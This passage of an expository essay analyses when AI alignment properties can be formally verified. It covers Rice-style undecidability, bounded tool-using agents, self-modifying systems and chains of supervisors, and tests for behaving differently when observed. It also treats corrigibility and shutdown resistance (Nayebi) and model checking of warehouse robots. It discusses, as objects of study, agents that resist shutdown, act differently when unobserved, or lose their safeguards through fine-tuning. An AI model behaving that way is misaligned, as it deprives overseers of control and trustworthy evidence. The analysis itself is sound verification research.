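Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, works out exactly which properties become decidable. The theorem covers any class of always-halting functions for which a computer can list the programs, including the functions that Matos studies and those computable in polynomial time. All decidable properties in such a class come from two basic kinds:

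- **Outputs on finitely many inputs.** For example, a verifier can decide whether a program outputs 7 on input 0 by running it.
- **A limit on complexity.** Define the complexity of a function's first n outputs as the position in the list of the first program that reproduces them. A verifier can decide whether this stays below a given bound that grows with n. The program under examination has some position k and reproduces its own outputs, so the complexity never exceeds k. The verifier therefore has to check only those n for which the bound is still below k.

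J's acceptance of every output on infinitely many inputs is in general not a property that can be built from these, as P shows.

### Halting is not necessary

Many systems, such as traffic-light controllers, are not supposed to halt. Suppose a controller has 20 bits of memory and no outside input. It has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million, so within about that many steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. If a verifier runs it for that long without seeing a violation, none will ever occur. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states more generally that a program with m bits of state that has not performed a forbidden operation within 2ᵐ steps never will. If the controller also reacts to sensors, the verifier lists the reachable combinations of controller and surroundings, as with the 160,000 positions of the robot and the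 person.

Melo and colleagues object that verifying a finite computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need a larger one to verify it, and so on. The objection holds for time but not for memory. To check the isolated controller, a verifier needs m bits for a copy of the controller's state, another m bits to count the steps, and a small amount of memory for its own program. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct verifier cannot use much less than m bits.

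Franco and Gershenson study agents made up of a language model and a set of tools. The model always halts, meaning it returns a next action whatever text it receives. They prove that no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will make a dangerous request on a given input. Their example, which they call a relay, has a tool run a program and, once the tool returns a result, requests that it run a dangerous one. The tool may never return a result, even though every call to the model ends.

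They then show that safety becomes decidable under four conditions:

- The model's context, which is the record of inputs and tool results that it works from, holds a fixed number of entries.
- Each entry has a maximum value.
- Every tool call ends.
- An algorithm can recognise a dangerous request.

There are then only finitely many possible contexts, so the agent either halts or returns to an earlier context and repeats itself. A verifier can simulate the agent until one of these happens, which makes the problem decidable even though the agent may run forever. If either the limit on tool time or the limit on entry size is removed, the problem becomes undecidable again. For example, if entries can grow, the agent can keep a step count in one of them and use it as P uses n.

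The condition about recognising dangerous requests is equivalent to requiring a computable judge. Franco and Gershenson point out that no limit on the agent can compensate for the lack of such a judge. If "dangerous" means "behaves like a certain harmful program on every input", then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can recognise all dangerous requests.

The table compares these cases.

| What the verifier can rely on | Is safety decidable? | Reason |
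|---|---|---|
| The system always halts, but inputs can have any length | No | P is safe only if M never halts |
| The system always halts, and inputs have at most L bits | Yes | The verifier can try all the inputs |
| The system may run forever, but has m bits of state | Yes | It repeats itself within 2ᵐ steps |
| Only the first T steps on a given input matter | Yes | The verifier can run it for T steps |
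| Any of these limits, but no computable judge | No | The verifier cannot recognise a violation |

Limits on inputs, state or horizon, together with a computable judge, make alignment decidable. Halting matters only where it supplies such a limit or ensures that there is an output to judge. The neural network that Melo and colleagues describe has such a limit because its input has L bits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly shows that safety is undecidable over an unlimited horizon, but that a randomized algorithm can decide it over a finite one in polynomial time.

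Even with a limit on running time, verification can be slow. Pérez-Acle considers a program with a limit of T steps that runs the verifier on its own text and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier finishes well within T steps, its prediction is wrong. A verifier that is always correct must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program, about as long as running it would take. In the worst case, then, no infallible advance check is much faster than running the program in isolation and blocking the forbidden operation if it occurs, which is a reason to use the output filter.

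### Safety on every finite machine

In a 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a verifier can exhaustively check a system on one fixed, finite machine. But he argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a guarantee that holds on every possible finite hardware configuration, and that this is undecidable by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

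Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns first-order logic, which expresses statements about objects and the relations between them, such as "every robot has a charger next to it". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with their relations, such as the layout of one warehouse. A program can check a sentence in one given layout by going through its objects. But the theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

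The proof again uses halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M as a grid of times and memory cells. The sentence states how the run starts, that each step follows M's rules, and that M halts at some point. If M halts, a finite grid fits this description. If M never halts, no finite grid does, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would confirm every case in which a machine never halts, and no algorithm can do this.

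The operator of a deployed system rarely needs an answer for every finite configuration. The owner of a warehouse robot, for example, needs to know whether it is safe on one computer in one building. A manufacturer that sells one controller for warehouses of any size does need a general answer. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for all sentences, and the short proof about the warehouse robot already covers floors of every size.

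Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI is different because it modifies itself and nobody can predict which configuration it will produce next. But a system that rewrites itself on the same hardware is limited to that hardware's memory. It has only finitely many possible configurations, so whether all of them are safe is decidable, although the check may be too slow to be practical. The question becomes undecidable only if the system can acquire memory without limit.

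### Systems that modify themselves

He also has a separate argument about self-modification. He describes it as a computable rule F that turns any program x into its next version, F(x). His Theorem 7 concerns the question whether x and F(x) have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. No algorithm can answer this for every x if F meets three conditions:

- What F(x) does depends only on what x does, and not on how x is written.
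- F turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output is unsafe, and so is its next version.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under F", and it is sound.

From this he derives Corollary 4, which states that even when x is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether F(x), the next version of x, will be safe. He calls this immediate, but an example in his own paper shows that it does not follow. In the example, "safe" means that a program gives an output on every input. F(x) gives the same output as x on input 0 and no output on any other input, so it is never safe. An algorithm that always answers "unsafe" therefore correctly decides whether F(x) will be safe.

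Theorem 7 still holds in this example. Since F(x) is always unsafe, x and F(x) have the same status exactly when x is unsafe, and no algorithm can decide that for every x. The problem is undecidable only because we don't know whether the current version is safe, which Corollary 4 assumes we know.

A different rule for producing the next version gives the result he wants. Suppose the current version of a controller keeps the robot parked and displays the text of a program M. The next version is the parked robot's controller from the halting argument, which runs M and causes a collision if M halts. The current version is safe whatever M is, because it never runs M. If an algorithm could decide, for every controller known to be safe, whether the next version will be safe, it would therefore solve the halting problem.

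Requiring every version to halt would not make the safety of the next version decidable in general. Like P, the next version can take a number n, run M for n steps, and output "collide" if M has stopped and "stay" otherwise. The update rule that produces this version meets all three conditions of Theorem 7 if "safe" means always giving an output and never giving "collide". So for some update rules, no algorithm can predict, for every system that is safe now, whether its next version will be safe.

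### Supervisors and restricted updates

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system supervise the first only moves the problem to the supervisor. To follow everything a general system might do, the supervisor must be equally general. If it also modifies itself, Theorem 7 applies to it too, and a third system supervising the second has the same problem. However many supervisors there are, the last one has no certificate. He applies this argument to debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which are proposals for using AI systems to help oversee others.

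The argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule that can make it unreliable, but designers do not have to build supervisors that way. The output filter is a fixed program that supervises an arbitrary model, and people need to verify it only once.

Gumbau Mezquita holds that weaker supervisors have blind spots. If a verifier checks a system only on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, an update can change the system's behaviour on some other input undetected. This is a serious problem for testing, but it does not affect the filter, which receives every input as it arrives, or a proof that works from the program's text and covers all inputs. The filter fails on harms that its judge, J, does not recognise, and more supervisors help with those only if one of them has a better judge.

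He also concedes that Theorem 7 does not apply to restricted self-modification. If a system may choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, it may have no way to turn itself from safe to unsafe, but he says it would lose some of its capacity for self-improvement. He discusses another option, which is to halt the system after each change and verify the new version before it acts. This works only if the system waits for the result, since otherwise the unverified version would act while the check runs.

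This concession conflicts with his broader claim that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose the warehouse robot rewrites its route planner every night but cannot alter the rule about occupied cells or the part of the program that enforces it. Its behaviour may keep changing for as long as it runs, and the original proof still covers every version. A system that could also rewrite its safety rule would need a new proof each time it did so.

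## Where particular alignment properties fall

"Alignment" covers requirements of different logical forms, and the form determines whether a verifier can confirm a violation, confirm compliance, or do neither. Take three requirements for the controller of the warehouse robot:

- It never takes an action on a given list, such as unlocking a fire door.
- It always eventually returns control. Whenever it takes over a forklift, it later hands the forklift back to the driver.
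- It behaves the same whether or not anyone observes it.

### "For every" and "there is"

Logicians rank such requirements in the arithmetical hierarchy. The rank depends on how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a statement that a program can check. We assume the controller has unlimited memory and its sensors can deliver only finitely many different readings at each step.

The ban on listed actions has the form "for every number n, the controller takes no listed action in its first n steps". A program can check any single n by simulating every sequence of n readings. Because the ban has only one "for every", it is on the first level of the arithmetical hierarchy, where a search can find any violation but cannot confirm that there is none. Gumbau Mezquita uses "unverifiability" both for completeness for this class, which rules out any decision algorithm, and for PSPACE-hardness,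 which by itself does not.

"Always eventually returns control" has the form "for every step at which the controller takes over, there is a later step at which it hands back". The alternation between "for every" and "there is" puts the property on the second level. A verifier with the imaginary device that answers every halting question could still only check the takeovers one by one to see whether control ever comes back. It would find any takeover that lasts forever, but if there were none, it would never finish. Without the device, no search can reliably confirm either that the property holds or that it fails.

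A deadline turns the requirement to return control into a safety property, as it does with parcel deliveries. "Returns control within 600 steps" needs no "there is" quantifier, so it drops to the first level.

### Comparing two runs

No single run can violate the requirement about observation. If the robot unlocks a door during an unobserved night shift, we can't tell whether it violated the requirement without knowing what it would have done under observation. According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements that relate several runs "hyperproperties" in 2008. Security researchers had studied one of these, noninterference, since 1982. It requires that what a secret user does not affect what an outsider sees. Here the secret is whether anyone is watching, and the outsider sees the robot's actions.

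Finkbeiner gives a strict version, called observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same public input to produce the same visible output at every step. If the controller is deterministic, two finite runs are enough to show a violation, so a program can search for one by running two copies of the controller side by side. In that case the requirement is on the first level, like the ban on listed actions.

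For a finite model, the search always ends. It works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model and start both in the same state.
2. Give both copies the same tasks and sensor readings, but set the input "observed" to yes in one and no in the other.
3. List every pair of states that the two copies can reach together.
4. If the copies act differently in some reachable pair, the requirement fails, and the two runs that lead there are the counterexample.

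Computer scientists call this self-composition. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) defines it for any number n of copies, whose joint states are all combinations of n states. Two copies of a model with 160,000 states therefore have 25.6 billion pairs of states. A computer that checks a billion pairs per second could go through them in 26 seconds. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of states. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) puts this check in the same complexity class as checking a requirement on single runs.

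Random choices make the problem harder. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between two equally short routes, two runs can differ even though observation has no influence, and self-composition reports a false violation. A weaker requirement avoids this, namely that for every observed run there is an unobserved run with the same actions. Finkbeiner reports that checking requirements of this form is PSPACE-complete in the number of states, and that each further alternation between "for every" and "there is" adds another exponential to the complexity. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) adds that for one very expressive logic of this kind the problem is undecidable even on finite models.

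The weaker requirement also ignores how likely runs are, because it compares only which ones are possible. A robot that takes the dangerous route in 1% of observed runs and 99% of unobserved ones satisfies it.

Both versions need a model in which "observed" is a separate input. A language model has no such input and can only infer from a task's text whether the task is a test. Someone must then specify which pairs of texts count as the same task, which no algorithm for comparing runs can do.

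### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down without resistance. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gives a formal definition in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (July 2025), building on five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. An assistant and a person interact in rounds. In each round the assistant acts, asks for approval and waits, or switches itself off. It is corrigible if four conditions hold in every round before shutdown:

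- **Shutdown on request.** If either party chooses "off", the system shuts down for good.
- **No interference.** The assistant never disables, hides or presses the off-switch, and no move increases the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing.
- **Corrigible progeny.** Every agent that it creates meets these same conditions in all later rounds.
- **Goal pursuit.** Within these limits, it maximises its usefulness at the task.

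These conditions differ in logical form. One finite run is enough to show that a switch was disabled. Expected loss of control is an average over many runs. Goal pursuit is defined by comparing the assistant's policy with every other policy it could have followed, so no single run can refute it.

Nayebi also proposes a design that meets the definition. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores: waiting for approval, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The weight on waiting is so large that replacing an unapproved action with a request for approval raises the sum whatever happens to the other scores. An agent that maximises the sum exactly will therefore always wait for approval in a single round.

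A real agent would have to learn the scores and would make errors. Over T rounds, Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure multiplies those errors by the sum of γ⁻ᵗ for t from 0 to T − 1, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. If γ is one quarter, the multiplier for ten rounds is 349,525. The guarantee is therefore weak for long interactions unless the learned scores are extremely accurate.

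The corrigibility guarantee also ends if an attacker overwrites the agent's values. Proposition 4 concerns such an agent and assumes nothing about it in advance. Let EVERBAD be the set of pairs of agent and environment in which the agent has a nonzero probability of violating corrigibility. No algorithm can decide whether a given pair is in EVERBAD. The proof uses the same argument as the parked robot example. For any program P, Nayebi builds an agent that takes one catastrophic action if P halts and otherwise idles, and places it in an environment that does nothing. The proof depends on the agent being arbitrary, so it does not apply if the hardware prevents changes to the part of the program that obeys the off-switch.

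*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues) argues that testing a model from the outside cannot guarantee that it will be aligned after an update. The paper points out that developers keep fine-tuning language models after testing them, and that training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can erase their safeguards.

### What oversight adds

Corollary 1 extends the result to overseers who have help, for example from debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Nayebi models an oversight protocol as an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines in one step whether a transcript of the protocol is valid. If the agent can also consult the oracle, it remains undecidable whether the agent ever violates corrigibility. For an oracle on level k of the arithmetical hierarchy, Nayebi places the problem on level k + 1. He concludes that no protocol of finite power can certify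 safety over an unlimited horizon.

The violating pairs, which make up EVERBAD, are defined by a leading "there is": "there is a time t such that some permitted run of length t contains a violation". If the agent is an ordinary program, a long enough simulation finds that time. The corollary's wording seems to contradict this, because it puts the violating agents among the sets defined by a leading "for every". But the formula in the proof, "for every time t, no permitted run of length t contains a violation", describes the safe pairs, which are outside EVERBAD. The simulator would need an oracle only if the agent consults one that no program can replace.

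For debate and amplification, in which a model breaks a question into smaller ones, the corollary reduces to Proposition 4. By Nayebi's classification, a program can check the transcripts of both, so an oracle for them adds nothing that an ordinary program lacks. For stronger oracles, the result requires the agent to have the same oracle as the overseer. If only the overseer could answer halting questions, the overseer could decide whether any given ordinary agent ever violates corrigibility by asking whether the search for a violation halts.

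### Certifying a limited horizon

Proposition 5 limits the check to the first H steps, where H grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of the agent and its environment. The verifier simulates many runs of H steps and records whether each contains a violation. It adds random noise to protect private data and returns "safe" if the average is below one quarter. According to the proposition, this procedure decides in randomised polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, as in current adversarial testing.

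The certificate is valid only if the simulator faithfully reproduces both the agent and its environment, and a program can recognise a violation from the record of a run. It covers only the first H steps, so an agent that first resists shutdown at step H + 1 still passes.

The proof also needs an assumption missing from the proposition, that violations are either impossible or frequent. An agent that resists shutdown in one run out of ten will usually pass, because its average is about 0.1. Lowering the threshold would not solve this in general. Suppose an agent picks random values for the variables of a 3-SAT formula and resists shutdown if and only if they satisfy it. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so a test that could determine whether the probability is exactly zero would solve an NP-complete problem. If the agent and its environment are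 both deterministic, one simulation of H steps gives the answer.

### Covering every input

Many alignment requirements concern every input a system could receive. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues from two theorems that no verifier for such requirements can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

Theorem 1 establishes that verification is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. The NP-hardness result rests on earlier work on neural networks, and the undecidability result follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. This reasoning does not cover an agent whose tools can store unlimited data, as Franco and Gershenson's relay shows.

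Agarwal illustrates Theorem 2, which concerns evidence, with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for x between those two values. If a tester tries no input in that range, it gets identical answers from both, and a sound tester must then reject both, since one is misaligned. With n test inputs, some gap between neighbouring inputs is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the alignment limit lies in the middle of that gap, the tester rejects every aligned system whose θ lies in the gap's lower half.

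This argument bounds only the number of queries, so it applies to testers who see nothing but outputs. A verifier that reads the program can look up θ and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal claims that the barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but it would not remain for a verifier that reads a network's weights, because the NP-complete problem behind Theorem 1 would then have an efficient algorithm. Even a tester without access to the program can use a single test at x = 0.05 to classify every system correctly except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal avoids this by setting the limit for alignment after the tester has chosen the inputs.

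The impossibility of having all three qualities survives these objections, since it follows from Theorem 1 alone if P differs from NP. Agarwal describes what remains when a project gives up one of them:

- **Without tractability**, solvers can verify moderately sized networks on bounded inputs, in exponential time in the worst case.
- **Without completeness**, faster tools can certify a limited region of inputs. Designers must then make sure that the inputs met in use stay inside it.
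- **Without soundness**, testing can estimate how often a system fails. Agarwal puts all current alignment evaluations in this group.

To illustrate the trade-off, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A sound but incomplete verifier, which computes a range of possible values for each unit in turn, certified the property on sub-regions covering up to 49% of that input region, but returned no verdict on those covering 64% or more.

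This verifier reads the weights and makes no queries, so the result does not support Theorem 2. The network also classified only 95% of a grid of points correctly, so it may violate the requirement, in which case no sound verifier should certify the whole square. A complete check would be quick, because the 32 units divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner.

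*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses Agarwal's theorems to argue that no general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended use. It concedes that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify. Agarwal recommends that a safety claim state which quality it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what that guarantee leaves out, which seems sound either way.

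### Hard policies and easy ones

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives five arguments that safe, highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers. One is a similar result, that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. To prove hardness, Yao turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that reads m bits as values for the variables, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete to decide.

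Yao formally assumes only that a system can produce any pattern of behaviour on m inputs, but the proof needs a policy that behaves correctly on 2ᵐ inputs. This gap is easy to fix because a network can evaluate a formula one operation at a time.

Yao also claims that the barrier applies when people tolerate some errors, and says society will demand a failure rate of one in a billion from high-stakes systems. At a thousand decisions a second, that rate still means a failure every 11.6 days on average. But the proof works only for tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of bits in the input, so that even one wrong input would exceed the tolerance. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29. A computer that checks a billion inputs a second could try all 537 million 29-bit inputs in about half a second. For an input of 8,000 bits, the tolerance would have to be smaller than about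 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸, which is far stricter than any regulator would require.

Yao answers objections to worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system or an attacker searches for the rare inputs that cause harm, so a low average failure rate is little comfort. This is a good reason to require safety on every input, and the coNP result holds for that requirement. However, the result concerns the worst policies as well as the worst inputs. A designer can still require safety on every input but use a policy built to be easy to verify, like the warehouse robot's. Nobody designs trained networks this way, and whether they resemble the hard cases is an empirical question that Yao's proof does not address.

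### A driving test for values

Strong assumptions about an agent can make a short test conclusive. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a "driver's test" that any agent could take. They call a robot exactly value aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function, which assigns a number to each state. They assume that the robot is rational (it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function). They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of features known to both parties.

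Suppose the warehouse robot and its owner both assign a reward of −1 to each step and a penalty to passing close to a person. The owner's penalty is 10, and the robot's is c. The short route passes close to one person, and a detour that avoids this takes three more steps, so the owner prefers the detour. The robot will always take the detour if c is greater than 3, even if c is not 10. If c is exactly 3, both routes are equally good for the robot and it may take either, so it does not count as aligned.

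In general, each such comparison gives a linear inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient exact test exists if the tester can ask for any of four things:

- the weights themselves
- the rewards of particular states
- the long-run values that the robot assigns to states and actions
- its preferences between courses of action

Exact verification requires more than watching the robot's actions, because a robot with c = 3 might take the detour a thousand times and then take the short route. But if testers can design the environments, they can verify alignment across an infinite family of environments by observing the robot's policy in only two.

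Agarwal's limit on finite evidence does not apply to these tests, because their assumptions let a few answers support conclusions about all of the robot's behaviour. Known features and a fixed reward function are plausible for a route planner. A language model, however, has no reward function that anyone can query, and its answers to questions about its preferences need not match what it does later. For robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues offer heuristic tests instead of proofs. Without assumptions like theirs, a system can also contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies related limits on filters for language models.

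## Finite models and the growth of the state space

A program can decide whether the warehouse robot is safe on a floor of 400 cells with one person, because it can list all 160,000 combinations of positions. Model checking extends this search to requirements about infinite runs, such as eventual delivery. In principle it gives a definite answer for any system with finitely many states, even one that never halts, but many systems have too many states to list in practice.

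### Searching for a forbidden run

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. German and Sistla, in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (1992), describe a standard way to check them. For the requirement that the robot eventually delivers every parcel it picks up, it works like this:

1. Negate the requirement. The forbidden behaviour is that the robot at some point picks up a parcel and never delivers it.
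2. Build an automaton for the forbidden behaviour, which is a small machine that reads a run one state at a time. Here it needs only two states. It starts in "waiting", and at any pick-up it may switch to "undelivered", where it can stay only until the robot delivers the parcel. It accepts a run if it can stay in "undelivered" forever.
3. Combine the automaton with the model of the robot and the person. A combined state records both positions, whether the robot carries a parcel, and the state of the automaton, so there are at most 160,000 × 2 × 2 = 640,000 of them.
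4. Among the combined states that the system can reach, search for a loop in which the automaton stays in "undelivered". If there is no such loop, the requirement holds. If there is one, the path to the loop and the loop itself form a counterexample.

For the warehouse robot, the search finds a loop in which neither the person in the narrow aisle nor the robot ever moves. The designers can then give the robot another route, or add the assumption that people eventually move on. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis point out in their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that a counterexample shows the source of a problem as well as its existence.

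Searching for loops is enough even if the robot never halts. Like the traffic-light controller, the combined system has finitely many states, so a run that violates the requirement must revisit an "undelivered" state, and the system could repeat the steps between the two visits forever. Safety properties are simpler to check because the search only has to look for a reachable collision.

### How quickly the states multiply

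The running time is proportional to the size of the model times the size of the automaton. According to German and Sistla, the automaton for a requirement f of length |f| has on the order of 2^|f| states. The running time is therefore linear in the number of states of the model but exponential in the length of the requirement. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002, *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*).

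Branching-time logic describes the possible futures from each state rather than single runs. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gives a verification algorithm for this logic whose running time is linear in the size of the requirement and in the size of the state graph.

Requirements are usually short, so the size of the model matters more than the size of the requirement. One robot and three people on a floor of 10,000 cells have 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ joint positions. A computer that checks a billion positions per second needs about 116 days to check them all, and storing one bit for each position takes 1,250 terabytes. Adding a fourth person raises the time to about 3,200 years.

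In *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking*, Berezin, Campos and Clarke (1998) attribute the state explosion problem mainly to the combination of parallel processes. Even if each process is simple, the number of joint states is the product of the processes' sizes. A procedure that is linear in the size of the state graph is therefore exponential in the number of processes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) say that model checking often becomes infeasible in practice with more than a few agents.

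*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) gives an example, although its models also include continuous motion, which adds to the difficulty. In one series of tests, the tool verified systems of one or two robots in a reported zero seconds. With three robots, it had still not succeeded after 60 seconds and more than 10,000 search nodes.

### Avoiding the full list of states

Symbolic model checkers store a set of states as a formula instead of a list. In the warehouse with three people, the robot shares a cell with a particular person in 10¹² joint positions, but the formula "the robot's cell equals the person's cell" describes them all. Model checkers usually store the formula as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one bit at a time.

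A cell number between 1 and 10,000 takes 14 bits. If the diagram tests the first bit of the robot's cell, then the first bit of the person's cell, then the two second bits and so on, it needs 42 tests. If it tests all the robot's bits first, it needs a separate branch for each cell number, which brings the total to about 49,000 tests. Symbolic search fails when the diagram grows exponentially. Sometimes a better order of bits prevents this, but for some operations, such as multiplying two numbers, every order produces a huge diagram.

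Bounded model checking looks for violations within a fixed number of steps k. Biere and Kröning explain that the tool encodes k steps of the system and the property as a single logical formula, which is satisfiable if there is a counterexample of length up to k. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver. For the robot and three people over 50 steps, the positions take only 4 × 14 × 51 = 2,856 true-or-false variables, although there are 10¹⁶ joint positions.

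If the solver finds no solution, the system is safe for k steps, but the first collision might happen at step k + 1. A solver can sometimes prove safety for all time by checking an invariant, a statement that every step preserves. The warehouse rule is easy to prove this way because the proof depends only on the previous step. If the proposed invariant is too weak, the method fails. The solver returns a step that starts from a state the system can never reach, and a person or a tool must find a stronger invariant.

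Another method is to merge states whose differences seem not to matter and to separate them again if necessary. Suppose the verifier records only whether each of the three people is in the robot's target cell or elsewhere. This leaves 2³ = 8 combinations. The merged model is an over-approximation, so if it is safe, the real system is too. Here the merged model is not safe, because it allows someone recorded as "elsewhere" to appear in the target cell one step later.

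The verifier tests this counterexample on the full model. The person would have to start next to the target cell, but the robot's rule forbids the move in that case, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier then splits "elsewhere" into "next to the target cell" and "further away". The refined model has 3³ = 27 combinations and no collision, which proves that the robot is safe.

For finite models, this process always ends, because the verifier can go no further than the original model. If it has to go that far, the model it checks is no smaller than the original. In *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) present a tool that lets the user choose the reduction and then produces a smaller model that either over-approximates or under-approximates the original. A violation found in an under-approximation also exists in the original, but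 finding none does not show that the behaviours left out of the smaller model are safe.

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint model. Suppose two robots drive towards each other in a wide aisle, each on its own side of a line. Each robot crosses the line only to avoid the other if the other has already crossed it. The verifier proves separately that each robot stays on its side in the next step if the other has stayed on its side so far. If each robot has a million states, the two proofs cover two million states, whereas the joint model may have 10¹².

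Although each proof assumes that the other robot obeys the rule, the reasoning is not circular. If a robot ever crossed the line, there would be a first step at which one did. Both robots had obeyed the rule until then, so the proofs show that neither could cross at that step. This argument does not work for liveness. If each robot eventually enters a crossing provided that the other eventually does, both may wait forever. The method also saves little if the assumption about the other robot must be almost as detailed as the robot itself.

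### Robots that engineers have checked

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers four robots that engineers modelled in RoboChart, a language based on state machines:

| Robot | States | Transitions | Properties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail robot | 8 | 11 | 3, including probabilities |
| Painting robot | 7 | 10 | 4, including reachability |
| Underwater vehicle | 5 | 18 | 1, on deadlock |
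| Maintenance robot | 25 | 35 | 4, including reachability and deadlock |

On a 1.6 GHz processor, generating the formal statements took 39 to 580 milliseconds per robot, and generating the evidence took 56 to 112 milliseconds. These times do not include model checking.

The models are small because a RoboChart state represents a stage of the robot's task rather than an exact position. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear site for radiation. Its patrol has four waypoint states, and it moves between them depending on whether it has arrived and on its battery level. A tool translates the model into a process algebra, a mathematical language for communicating processes, and the model checker FDR4 checks it, including its timing. During the patrol, the safety controller must keep the robot from entering unsafe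 zones. A proof about this model covers the controller's decisions, but whether the robot stops before the edge of a zone also depends on its sensors, brakes and speed.

Engineers can check for collisions between many robots by comparing them in pairs, which avoids joint states. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot computes the positions it could soon reach and compares them with those of every other robot. One round takes at most half a second, and the work per robot grows in proportion to the size of the swarm. The paper reports that the onboard computer could handle 3,968 robots, but this is a theoretical limit on computing power calculated from measured running times, and no swarm of that size was measured. Each round covers only a short time ahead, so the robots must keep repeating it.

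### Checking a fixed policy when outcomes are random

If the sensors sometimes fail, it may be impossible to prove that no collision can occur, but the verifier can calculate the probability of a collision. This calculation is much easier if the robot has a fixed policy, a rule for choosing its actions.

If the policy needs only finite memory and everything else in the model is random with known probabilities, the robot and its surroundings form a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. Suppose, for example, that each time the robot enters a certain aisle, it delivers its parcel with probability 0.9, collides with probability 0.001, and otherwise returns to the start of the aisle. The probability x that it collides before it delivers, however many attempts it makes, satisfies the single equation x = 0.001 + 0.099x, so x is about 0.00111.

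A model with n states yields up to n linear equations of this kind, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in n. For requirements in linear temporal logic, *The complexity of probabilistic verification* gives an algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of the program and exponential in the length of the requirement.

Because people do not move with known probabilities, a cautious verifier allows them any permitted move and must find the worst sequence of choices. The time this takes is still polynomial in the size of the program, but doubly exponential in the size of the requirement. Whether or not the probabilities are known, state explosion returns when the program is described as several parallel components.

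### Whether a safe policy exists

Designers who don't yet have a policy may ask whether any policy is safe enough. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. If the robot always sees the full state, computing the policy most likely to keep it safe takes time polynomial in the number of states.

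The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes robots whose control software already repeats such calculations as the map of the surroundings changes. The calculations can also trade off several goals, such as battery life and mission time.

The problem is harder if the robot sees only part of the state, for example because a crate hides a person. A good policy may then depend on everything the robot has observed so far. If its sensors report whether each of five cells is occupied, there are 32 possible readings per step and about 10¹⁵ possible histories after ten steps.

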